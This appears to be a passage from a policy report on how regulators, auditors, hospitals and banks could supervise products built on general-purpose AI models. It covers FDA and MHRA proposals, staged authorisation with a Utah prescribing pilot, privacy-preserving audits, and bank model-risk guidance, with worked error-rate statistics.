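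Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and new ways to pay for audits. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke a firm's accreditation. Some of the team work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if governments adopted the proposal. That is a reason to look closely at the recommendations on payment, but not to dismiss the others.

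The AI Office plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed the criteria with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should have expertise in the subject and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

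Even a good audit of a developer would not show whether a hospital's discharge assistant works. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, and stricter ones for uses such as health and defence. A public hospital's purchase contract could require both an audit and a test of the finished product.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test a public product without permission may break its terms of use, for example if the terms forbid automated messages or attempts to get around safeguards. A study of how a chatbot responds to suicidal patients also involves many messages that the company could mistake for abuse. The company might close the researchers' accounts during the study or threaten to sue.

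Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", rules that protect people who do safety research or audits in good faith. The chief worry is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, or that a careless researcher could expose patients' data and escape liability. To try to prevent this, they would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. In health, these might include using invented patients and giving the company time to repair a dangerous flaw before publication. That time would need a fixed limit, or the company could delay publication indefinitely.

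A developer can promise such protection in its terms of use without waiting for a legislature, but a law would be more dependable because the developer can withdraw its promise. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but those rules cover breaches that people learn about through their work. They would protect a developer's engineer more clearly than a university team that tests a public chatbot.

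### Usage figures and model registries

Developers could share some useful information without letting anyone inspect a model or read a conversation. If they disclosed how often hospitals use their models, regulators could allow for growth in use when they compare incident reports from one year to the next. With figures for each model version, regulators could also estimate how many patients a faulty update might have affected.

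Developers can object that such figures reveal their market share and customers to competitors. To address this, regulators could publish rounded totals after a delay and keep the exact numbers confidential. A harder problem is that the developer may not know which requests come from hospitals. It sees the software company's account, and the contract may forbid it to store the text. The software company can more easily count uses of the discharge assistant, so a disclosure rule for developers alone would miss much medical use.

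A model registry would list each version of a model, the dates it was in service and the products built on it. If a hospital found that one version was omitting allergies, an official could find every other product that used that version and warn the affected hospitals. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk AI systems, and national authorities can order a provider to register. But that database is organised by system, so officials could use it this way only if each entry also named the model and its current version.

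The biggest objection to a registry is that it would reveal commercial relationships and help attackers find targets. Someone who found a way to hijack a model could look up which hospitals and banks use it. Officials could keep the links between models and products secret, much as the FDA's idea of confidential files on foundation models would keep technical details from the public. Registries also go out of date quickly, because suppliers can switch models within a day. Automatic updates from the supplier's software would be more reliable than a yearly form.

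### Questions about data that stay with their owner

A hospital can sometimes answer an evaluator's question without handing over records. The evaluator writes a program, such as one that counts summaries that omit an allergy, and tests it on invented records in the same format. The hospital checks the program, runs it on the real records and returns only the count.

Even a count can reveal something about one person. If the number of patients with HIV rises from 41 to 42 on a day when the hospital adds only one patient to the data, anyone who knows who that patient is also knows the diagnosis. Differential privacy limits this danger by adding random noise to the answer. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D*′ that differ by one patient, and for any set of possible answers *A*,

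P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *A*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *A*)

A smaller ε gives more privacy because the answer depends less on any one patient. If each patient changes a count by at most 1, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε satisfies ε-differential privacy. The noisy count is then within about 3/ε of the true count 95% of the time.

If the hospital chooses ε = 0.5, the margin is 6. If 400 of 20,000 summaries omit an allergy, the reported number will usually be between 394 and 406, and the rate will still be very close to 2%. But if three summaries contain a fatal error, the reported number could be anything from −3 to 9. The noise therefore barely affects estimates of common errors but can hide rare, dangerous ones. Each question about the same patients also weakens their privacy. Ten such questions have a combined ε of 5, which raises the factor e^ε from about 1.6 to 148, so the hospital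 has to limit the number of questions.

Another technique, secret sharing, lets several hospitals calculate a total without revealing their own numbers. Each hospital splits its number into random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. Suppose three hospitals have had 12, 7 and 9 allergic reactions since an update:

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | True number |
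|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | −63 | 35 | 12 |
| Hospital B | −20 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Hospital C | 31 | 8 | −30 | 9 |
| Sum of pieces received | 51 | −40 | 17 | 28 |

Each hospital publishes only the sum in its column, and the three sums add up to 28. Real systems use much larger random numbers and more careful arithmetic, so a single piece reveals nothing. Two hospitals that share their pieces can still work out the third hospital's number, as they could from any published total.

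NIST reports that CAISI has signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit known for software that analyses data remotely. Such research could make these methods easier for hospitals to use, but their main weakness will remain, which is that an evaluator who cannot read the records can count only the faults somebody has already thought of. The evaluator also has to trust that the hospital ran the program on all its records. One compromise is for the evaluator to use counts to find the wards or model versions with the most errors, then read a small sample of the records from those wards or versions at the hospital.

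## How health regulators supervise products built on general-purpose models

A medical device regulator has powers that outside testers lack. It can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, require the manufacturer to keep collecting safety data afterwards (post-market surveillance), and order the product off the market. But these powers cover only medical devices, and whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for.

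### The intended-purpose test and the gap it leaves

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. EU and UK law have similar definitions, under which the label, instructions and advertising show what the maker intends. Two products can therefore contain the same model and give the same answers but differ in legal status. A company that sells a chatbot to tell people with asthma when to go to hospital is selling a medical device. If another company sells the same model as a general assistant, device law normally doesn't apply, even when someone with asthma asks it whether to go to hospital.

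The test works well for ordinary goods such as kitchen scales, whose maker shouldn't need a regulator's approval just because a customer might weigh out medicine on them. But it works badly for general chatbots, which answer health questions from millions of people every day, as OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT show. A company that sells an asthma chatbot to 500 patients has to collect safety data on it, while the developer of a general chatbot that advises far more people with asthma has no such duty under device law. The test also discourages openness, because if that developer studied its chatbot's asthma advice and advertised good results, the chatbot could become a medical device under the law.

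Regulators could decide which products need approval based on how people use them instead of what their makers claim, but search engines and health magazines might then need approval too. A narrower rule could require the maker of any chatbot with a very large number of health conversations to report dangerous errors, without requiring approval before the chatbot answers health questions.

Software for professionals has a further exemption in the US. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions, known as clinical decision support. Among other things, the FDA asks whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can check the basis for a recommendation.

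Under guidance from the UK regulator, the MHRA, ambient voice products are not medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. By the same reasoning, a discharge assistant that only drafts summaries might also fall outside device law, although a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can kill a patient. The assistant would probably become a device if the software company added a feature that recommended an antibiotic. The MHRA advises users of the exempt voice products to consider for themselves what they need for safe use, so checking is left to the hospital.

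The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI also cover general-purpose systems, but they interpret the AI Act rather than medical device law. They could bring a general chatbot under the Act's rules for emergency triage without making it a medical device.

| | When software is a medical device | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| US | The maker intends a medical use; some decision support for professionals is exempt | The FDA is considering how to regulate generative AI devices but has set no new policy |
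| UK | The maker intends a medical use; tools that only transcribe or summarise for a clinician may be exempt | The MHRA will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them |
| EU | The maker intends a medical use | The AI Act's duties for high-risk devices apply from August 2028 |

In the US, the FDA seems to have authorised few products built on language models so far. The trade news site MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but that most do not include generative AI. One that does is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc as a narrow, clinician-supervised product in which a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed protocol runs underneath. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get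 medical software through the FDA.

### The FDA's discussion paper and its risk grid

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about these devices. The paper sets no policy and is neither draft nor final guidance. It creates no expectations about the evidence companies must submit, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

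Formal policy on generative AI-enabled medical devices may take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products. If it does this again, companies will see the new discussion paper's ideas in the FDA's questions about their products long before guidance appears.

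The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, the software gives information without pointing to a particular action, such as a risk score for heart disease. At the second, it directs somebody to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest, it acts alone. The second scale measures how much harm could result if somebody relied on a wrong output. The table shows some of the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them.

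| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard for device makers that combines the probability of harm with its severity. As the software becomes more independent, fewer people check its output, so a mistake is more likely to reach a patient.

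If a product like ChatGPT Health were a device, the FDA would look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end by telling someone what to do. It would also count errors in both directions, so a product that sent everyone to the emergency department would fail too. Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice would not make it less directive, according to Innolitics. The FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an answer.

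The discharge assistant is harder to place. It scores low for independence because it only drafts text and a doctor has to sign. But a busy doctor may sign without reading closely, and the draft then goes into the record almost as if the software had acted alone. To place such a product accurately, the FDA would need data on how often clinicians correct its drafts, which hospitals can collect only after release.

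Covington points out that the paper does not say how much testing each part of the grid would require. The paper also does not explain how the grid relates to the existing US device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Until the FDA settles both points, a company can place its product on the grid but cannot tell how much testing that position requires or how it relates to the product's device class.

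### Testing a product the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA is considering assessing generative AI much as medicine assesses doctors, since both face more situations than anyone can test. Medical schools test a doctor's knowledge, senior doctors supervise her practice, and she has to keep proving her competence afterwards. The first part of the FDA's approach is benchmarking, or standardised tests that involve no patient care. The paper lists ten abilities, from which a company would choose those that fit its product's purpose and risk.

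| Ability | What a tester might look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Escalates in time and does not give false reassurance |
| Staying within its purpose | Resists manipulation, but does not refuse reasonable requests |
| Handling uncertainty | Avoids false confidence and defers to a clinician when it should |
| Clinical knowledge | Follows current guidelines and knows which drugs interact |
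| Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions and does not settle on a diagnosis too soon |
| Calculation | Adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and notices implausible values |
| Communication | Uses language the patient understands and does not encourage blind trust |
| Consistency | Gives stable answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Fairness between groups | Works for different dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
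| Acting as an agent | Notices when a tool fails and asks a person before doing anything irreversible |

The list covers most of the faults that independent researchers have found in released products. ChatGPT Health's answers about the asthma patient would count against it under the first ability, and the changing transfusion advice that Landon's team recorded would fall under consistency. Omissions are less prominent on the list, but a summary that leaves out an allergy would presumably fail on clinical knowledge or information gathering.

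The FDA would test "the final user-facing device", including its instructions and filters, rather than the foundation model alone. Companies would have to set the pass mark in advance. The graders should be independent of both the company and the model's developer, and Innolitics reports that this would also apply to language models used as graders. GPT-4.1, which rated GPT-4o's effect on care in the first Penda study, would not meet that standard because OpenAI developed both models.

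The second part is clinical confirmation, because benchmarks may miss problems that appear with real patients. A company might test its product on data from past patients or run it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden from staff. It could also use trained actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. Riskier products would need more rigorous methods. Using actors would address OpenAI's objection to the ChatGPT Health study, because actors can answer the chatbot's questions. But an actor who has learned the case may describe it better than a frightened patient would, so this method could overstate how well a product works at home.

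Arnold & Porter adds that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could run some of these tests and maintain the data for them. A shared test would let the agency compare products directly. It would need to be replaced regularly, because the FDA warns that models may have been trained on public benchmarks and that products soon score too close to the top for the results to distinguish between them.

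### Monitoring the product and the model underneath

After release, a company could repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The pre-release results would be the baseline. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do part of the supervision.

Most companies that build medical products on language models do not control the models. The discussion paper therefore says manufacturers should consider how to monitor the device "and the underlying foundation model as applicable", in a passage that DHInsights quotes. Covington says the FDA wants to know which contracts and technical controls would help manufacturers notice and respond to a model update.

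If the developer announces an update and keeps the old version running, the discharge assistant's maker can test both versions on the same records. It can then keep using the old one while it adjusts its instructions.

If the developer gives no notice, the software company has to detect the change itself. Innolitics has argued since 2024 for running a test every night. With 100 test cases a night, the control chart described earlier would detect a doubling of omissions in about six nights instead of six weeks. False alarms would be more frequent, at about one every 14 months. The nightly test would detect a new model but not a change in the hospital's patients, because the test cases stay the same, so somebody would still have to review real summaries.

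The FDA also has to decide which changes need its permission. Arnold & Porter describes a range of options, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. A predetermined change control plan falls between these, with the FDA agreeing in advance to certain kinds of change and to the tests each must pass. Such a plan suits a company that knows what it will change, but is harder to write for a product built on another company's model, because the software company cannot know what the next version will do. The plan could still specify the test and bar any new version from going live until it omits allergies no more often than the old one.

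The existing quality rules also have a gap. Lenz notes that they require companies to verify a released product again after changing its design. But a generative AI product may change continuously, or perform worse without any change that its maker would recognise as a new design.

### Master files for foundation models

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that device makers need information from model developers. The model can determine what a product refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running, but the device maker may have little access to these details. The FDA suggests that developers could put them in a "Foundation Model Device Master File", which only the FDA would read.

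In outline, a developer would send the FDA a confidential file describing its model. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, its safeguards and the developer's promises about notice of updates. A software company using the model would then ask the developer for permission to refer to the file, and the FDA would read it alongside the company's application. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that the file would not authorise the model for any use. The software company would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

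One file could support applications from dozens of companies, so each would not have to negotiate for the same confidential information. An FDA reviewer who saw a weakness in the model could look for it in every product that cites the file. However, filing would be voluntary, and the discussion paper concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that earns little from medical products might decide that the legal risk of listing its model's failures in healthcare outweighs the extra sales. Large hospital groups could give developers more reason to file by buying only products built on models whose developers have done so.

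Secrecy limits how useful a file is after the model's release. If the developer tells only the FDA about an update, neither the software company nor the hospital can test for new omissions. The developer should therefore promise notice of updates in its contract with the software company as well as in the file.

### More uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after release. This change would affect patients more directly than anything else in the paper.

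Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before sale for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a model in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can find failures that no one predicted. The firm has an interest in the outcome because its clients would save money. But it is right that a study before sale measures one version of a model, as the trials in Kenya showed.

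Use after release can provide much more evidence than testing before sale. Suppose a company tests the discharge assistant on 300 real cases before sale and finds no dangerous errors. By the 3/*p* rule used earlier, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 cases, which might mean a year of extra work for the company, but a hospital that writes 200 summaries a day produces that many in 15 days. However, if the true rate were 1%, about 30 of those 3,000 patients would have a dangerous error in their summary, and the errors would stay in their records unless someone checked each summary.

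Such a trade is fair only if the monitoring happens and the regulator acts on the results. A review cited by Dolin's team found monitoring plans for few of the AI health tools registered with the FDA, which is hard to reconcile with Innolitics's belief that any serious manufacturer would monitor its product anyway. Lenz adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its ideas for control after release. Existing FDA guidance allows later data to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Its caution is understandable while it is unsure that it could make a company finish the promised monitoring.

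### What commenters told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments were submitted and that their advice varied widely. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a campaign by groups representing healthcare providers to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable for faults in the model, but less so for faults that the developer cannot see because they depend on the hospital, such as a broken connection to the allergy list.

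The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation (AMA). Business groups broadly agreed that rules should match risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business federation, supports the two scales in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to guide risk management and evidence. It warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition, which would leave the gap for general chatbots as it is.

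The US health department says the exercise will inform future guidance, according to MedTech Dive. It has given no date.

### What the UK Commission recommended

Britain is closer to a decision. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by the hospital doctor Alastair Denniston. After hearing from more than 12,000 people, the commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main conclusion was that regulators should follow an AI device throughout its working life and rely less on a single approval at the start. The table shows the recommendations that matter most after release.

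| Recommendation | What would change |
|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | A new product could enter limited use under close supervision before full authorisation |
| Performance reporting | Manufacturers would report more regularly, and would have a set way to report worsening performance and new risks |
| Shared responsibility | Manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators would each have defined duties |
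| Yellow Card reform | The reporting scheme for patients and staff would improve |
| Public safety information | Anyone could search for incidents involving a particular AI device |
| Enforcement | The MHRA could fine manufacturers that break the rules |

Regular performance reports could give regulators error rates, which incident counts cannot provide. If the discharge assistant's maker had to report the number of summaries written and the share of a random sample that omitted an allergy, the MHRA could compare rates from year to year. The MHRA would first need to define an omission, because otherwise each manufacturer would choose the definition that suited it.

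Manufacturers and healthcare providers would share responsibility partly through contracts. HTN reports that these contracts should state the risk controls each side has promised, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For the discharge assistant, the company could promise to give 30 days' notice before updating the model, and the hospital could promise to review 100 drafts a week. The government would also develop a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use AI.

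Yellow Card reform has to start with awareness, because many clinicians do not know that the scheme already covers AI devices, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. Telling them would probably produce more reports in the first year of a campaign even if devices became no more dangerous, and the MHRA should explain this when it publishes the figures. A searchable public record would also let hospitals check a product's history before buying it.

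The MHRA could fine manufacturers that break the law and put patients at risk, according to AJ Bell's *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches*. Fines are a good response to concealment, such as failing to report that the assistant had begun to omit allergies. Fining a company because its reported performance fell would be a mistake, since the company would respond by measuring less.

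The Commission also criticised how manufacturers classify their own products. Many register AI software as Class I, the lowest risk class, by self-declaration, so regulators know little about its risks and benefits. According to HTN, the Commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight before use and wants a clearer definition of when software is a medical device. A new definition could narrow the regulatory gap for general chatbots, depending on how it treats products whose makers claim no medical purpose.

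### The government's response and AI Airlock

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out first steps for each, but acceptance does not itself change the rules. The government has so far committed only to exploring staged authorisation, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

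The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices. The FDA is also asking about this problem of model updates. A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027. The consultation on which AI products count as devices, and in which class, begins next year.

The MHRA also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock on the day of the response. AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators try out new ways of supervising real products before writing them into rules. The third phase focuses on post-market surveillance and on managing devices over their working life. It has government funding for three years, and the MHRA planned to choose the first companies in November 2026.

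Tests in a regulatory sandbox like AI Airlock could answer practical questions that the recommendations leave open, such as how best to detect a model update or how many summaries a hospital can review each week before other work suffers. The companies that apply will probably be better prepared than average, so methods that work in the sandbox may need simplifying for a small supplier or an overstretched hospital.

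### Staged authorisation, worked through with a pilot in Utah

The Commission compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new product would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation as it proved itself in real use. HTN reports that this could happen through partnerships with healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls while evidence builds.

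The US state of Utah has approved a pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI product from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review. The product can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Utah had earlier allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, so issuing a first prescription gives the software more responsibility.

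The doctor's role in the Nolla pilot shrinks in three stages. The last column applies the 3/*p* rule, assuming doctors find no serious errors.

| Patients | What the doctor does | Highest true error rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | About 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | About 0.6%, counting all 500 patients |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

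A clean record over 100 patients is weak evidence. If the product made a serious error in 1% of cases, it would still have a 37% chance of completing the first stage without one. Its chance of completing all 500 without one would be less than 1%, so the second stage is a much harder test. A single serious error among the 500 would raise the highest plausible rate of serious errors from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

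These limits hold only if the product stays the same. If the company switched to a new model after patient 300, only 200 of the first 500 cases would involve the new version, and the limit for that version would be 1.5%. A regulator should restart the count after a major update, or at least require the new version to match the old one on the earlier cases. The limits also hold only if later patients resemble earlier ones. Results from adults with mild acne who volunteer for a pilot are weak evidence of how the product will perform for teenagers with severe acne a year later.

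The doctor must also be able to recognise an error. A doctor can see that the product chose the wrong cream for the symptoms in the record, but may not discover an unmentioned pregnancy or that the rash was not acne. Some of these mistakes become visible only when the patient gets worse, so contacting patients a few weeks later would catch more of them than a second look at the same record.

In the third stage, new problems may take time to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the product issues 500 prescriptions a week, the doctor checks 20 of them, and an update raises the rate of serious errors to 2%. The doctor would have a 33% chance of finding a serious error in any one week and would find the first after three weeks on average. By then, about 30 patients would have received a faulty prescription. Checking more prescriptions in the first few weeks after each update would shorten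 the delay.

This schedule seems reasonable for acne creams. The product rates high for independence on the FDA's grid, but its mistakes usually do limited harm and patients can stop using a cream. The same schedule would be far too lenient for insulin, because the number of cases at each stage should depend on how much harm a mistake can do. Regulators would need about 30,000 reviewed decisions without a dangerous error to be confident that an insulin product made fewer than one such error in 10,000 decisions.

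Patient numbers alone are also a poor reason to loosen supervision. Each step needs an error limit that the product must meet before it moves forward, and a rule for moving it back. For example, a pharmacist might start by checking all 3,000 of the discharge assistant's summaries over 15 days, which would take 150 hours at three minutes each. If the pharmacist found no dangerous error, the hospital could move to checking a daily sample. One confirmed dangerous omission would bring back full checking until the software company had found the cause.

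### Arguments over early supervised use

Supporters of early use can argue that some evidence comes only from real use. Penda's clinical officers ignored many of AI Consult's alerts until the company began coaching them, which testing the model alone would not have revealed. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in the NHS, says in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company would gain from a monitoring requirement, but Penda's results in Kenya support his claim.

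If a product helps, delaying it until full authorisation also deprives patients of the benefit. Many people will not wait, because they can ask a general chatbot today, and hospital staff already write their own prompts without telling anyone. A supervised product that keeps logs may well be safer than these alternatives. This seems to me the best reason for early access, though it assumes that people would switch to the supervised product.

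The first objection to staged authorisation is that patients bear the risk. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), Denniston and his deputy, Henrietta Hughes, write that the system must keep out technologies that are unsafe, ineffective or "not yet ready". A product with provisional authorisation has not yet been shown to be ready, and patients may not know that they are helping to test it. The Commission wants patients to know when AI is involved in their care and to be able to opt out where possible. Patients should also know when a product's authorisation is provisional.

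Supervision may be weaker in practice than on paper. A doctor who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may read the next ten less carefully. Some of the potentially harmful advice from the older version of AI Consult also appeared in clinical officers' final notes. The regulator could measure this by planting a few faulty prescriptions among real ones and counting how many the doctor catches before they reach a patient. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, says the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

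Provisional permission can also be hard to withdraw. Once a hospital has reorganised its work around the discharge assistant, switching it off means finding doctors to write 200 summaries a day. The company will have customers and investors by then, and a regulator with ambiguous evidence may prefer to extend the trial period. An authorisation that expires on a fixed date would help, because the company would have to justify renewing it.

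Another weakness of staged authorisation is that counting errors does not show whether patients do better with the product than without it. Since only some clinics can have the product in the early stages, a regulator could choose them at random, as in a stepped-wedge trial. This would cost little more than the supervision itself, and it would give the NHS the comparison that most of its earlier AI evaluations lacked.

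Regulators also have to consider companies that never apply for authorisation. If the staged process is slow and expensive, a company can avoid it by selling a general assistant and making no medical claims. The MHRA's consultation on what counts as a device will therefore affect how many products enter the first stage.

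## How finance and critical infrastructure supervise AI in use

Bank supervisors judge the bank, including how well it manages the models it uses, whereas medical device regulators mostly judge products. A bank supervisor can therefore ask about a general-purpose model without first deciding whether it counts as a regulated product. The bank may be unable to answer, however, because the methods banks use to check models rely on access to the models' inner workings.

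### Model risk management, step by step

Banks have long used statistical models, for example to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or somebody misuses it. US regulators issued guidance on this risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, written jointly with two other agencies. For a credit score that a bank builds itself, the process runs roughly like this:

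1. **Inventory.** The bank lists the score with its purpose, owner, version and data. It also rates how much depends on the score, since a model that decides billions in mortgages needs more checking than one that forecasts demand for cash machines.
2. **Independent validation.** Experts who did not build the score, and who have enough standing to get it changed, examine its design and data. They then compare its predictions with what borrowers did.
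3. **Limits on use.** The bank approves the score for particular decisions, such as car loans under $50,000. If it urgently needs the score before validation is complete, it can set tighter limits and watch the results more closely.
4. **Continuing performance checks.** The bank keeps comparing predictions with results and sets thresholds in advance. A score that crosses one may need an adjustment or a replacement.
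5. **Review after changes.** If the bank changes the score or wants to use it for a new kind of loan, validators look at it again.

Suppose the score predicts that 60 of 2,000 borrowers (3%) will default. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move that number by more than about 15 either way. If 90 borrowers default, the validators know that something is wrong, although the cause could be a recession rather than the score.

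Banks have an advantage over hospitals here because they eventually learn which borrowers defaulted. But they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so a score that wrongly rejects good applicants can look excellent.

### What breaks when the model belongs to somebody else

Suppose the bank buys a loan assistant built on an outside developer's general-purpose model. The assistant reads applicants' payslips and bank statements and lists their income and debts for a loan officer. The developer does not disclose its training data and replaces the model whenever it chooses.

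| Step | What goes wrong | What the bank can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The entry for the model's version may be out of date | Record the version with every loan file, if the supplier reveals it |
| Validation | Nobody at the bank can examine the design or the training data | Test the assistant on past applications with known debts |
| Limits on use | Little, if the assistant does one fixed task | Bar it from recommending approval or refusal |
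| Performance checks | Defaults say little about the assistant, because the credit score and the loan officer also affect who gets a loan | Compare its lists of debts with credit bureau records |
| Review after changes | The bank may not know that there was a change | Rerun fixed test cases and demand notice in the contract |

Review after changes is weakened most. If validation takes three months and the developer replaces the model every six, the bank uses an unvalidated version half the time, unless the developer keeps the old version running during validation. The bank could validate faster by testing less, but a "validated" entry in its inventory would then provide less assurance.

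Validation is also harder when the bank does not know how the assistant was trained. Good results on past applications show that the assistant read those documents correctly, but they give the bank little basis for predicting which others it will misread. It might misread payslips in an unusual format, for example. The US agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory is not always practical and suggest comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which are meant to show what drives an output. A comparison can mislead if both models learned from similar data and make the same mistake.

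Limits on use work best because the bank controls them. US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and a bank could not honestly do so if a language model had made the decision for reasons nobody can trace. An assistant that only lists an applicant's debts avoids much of that problem, and a loan officer can check the list against the documents. Limits are far harder to enforce on a general chat tool because staff can ask it about anything.

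### US guidance leaves generative models out

The agencies' guidance addresses these difficulties in a section on vendor products. It acknowledges that a bank may never see the underlying code, data or method, but says the principles still apply. It asks for validation by the bank or an outside party and ongoing monitoring of the product's accuracy. This would be a reasonable starting point for the loan assistant, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the whole document because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

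The guidance is also weak for the models it does cover. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the standards are not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring them. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The bulletin also withdrew older documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

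Regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe uses of generative AI, and the agencies tell banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance can also apply indirectly, because it treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk. If the loan assistant supplies the debts that go into an ordinary credit score, the score's validators have good reason to ask how often the assistant gets them wrong. If the assistant instead writes directly to a loan officer, the guidance gives the bank no such reason to check, though the risk may be just as large.

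In April the OCC said the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that by June regulators were putting questions about AI to banks, in writing and in conversation, but were not yet prescriptive. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October the Federal Reserve and two other regulators were asking specifically whether banks use Chinese models, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

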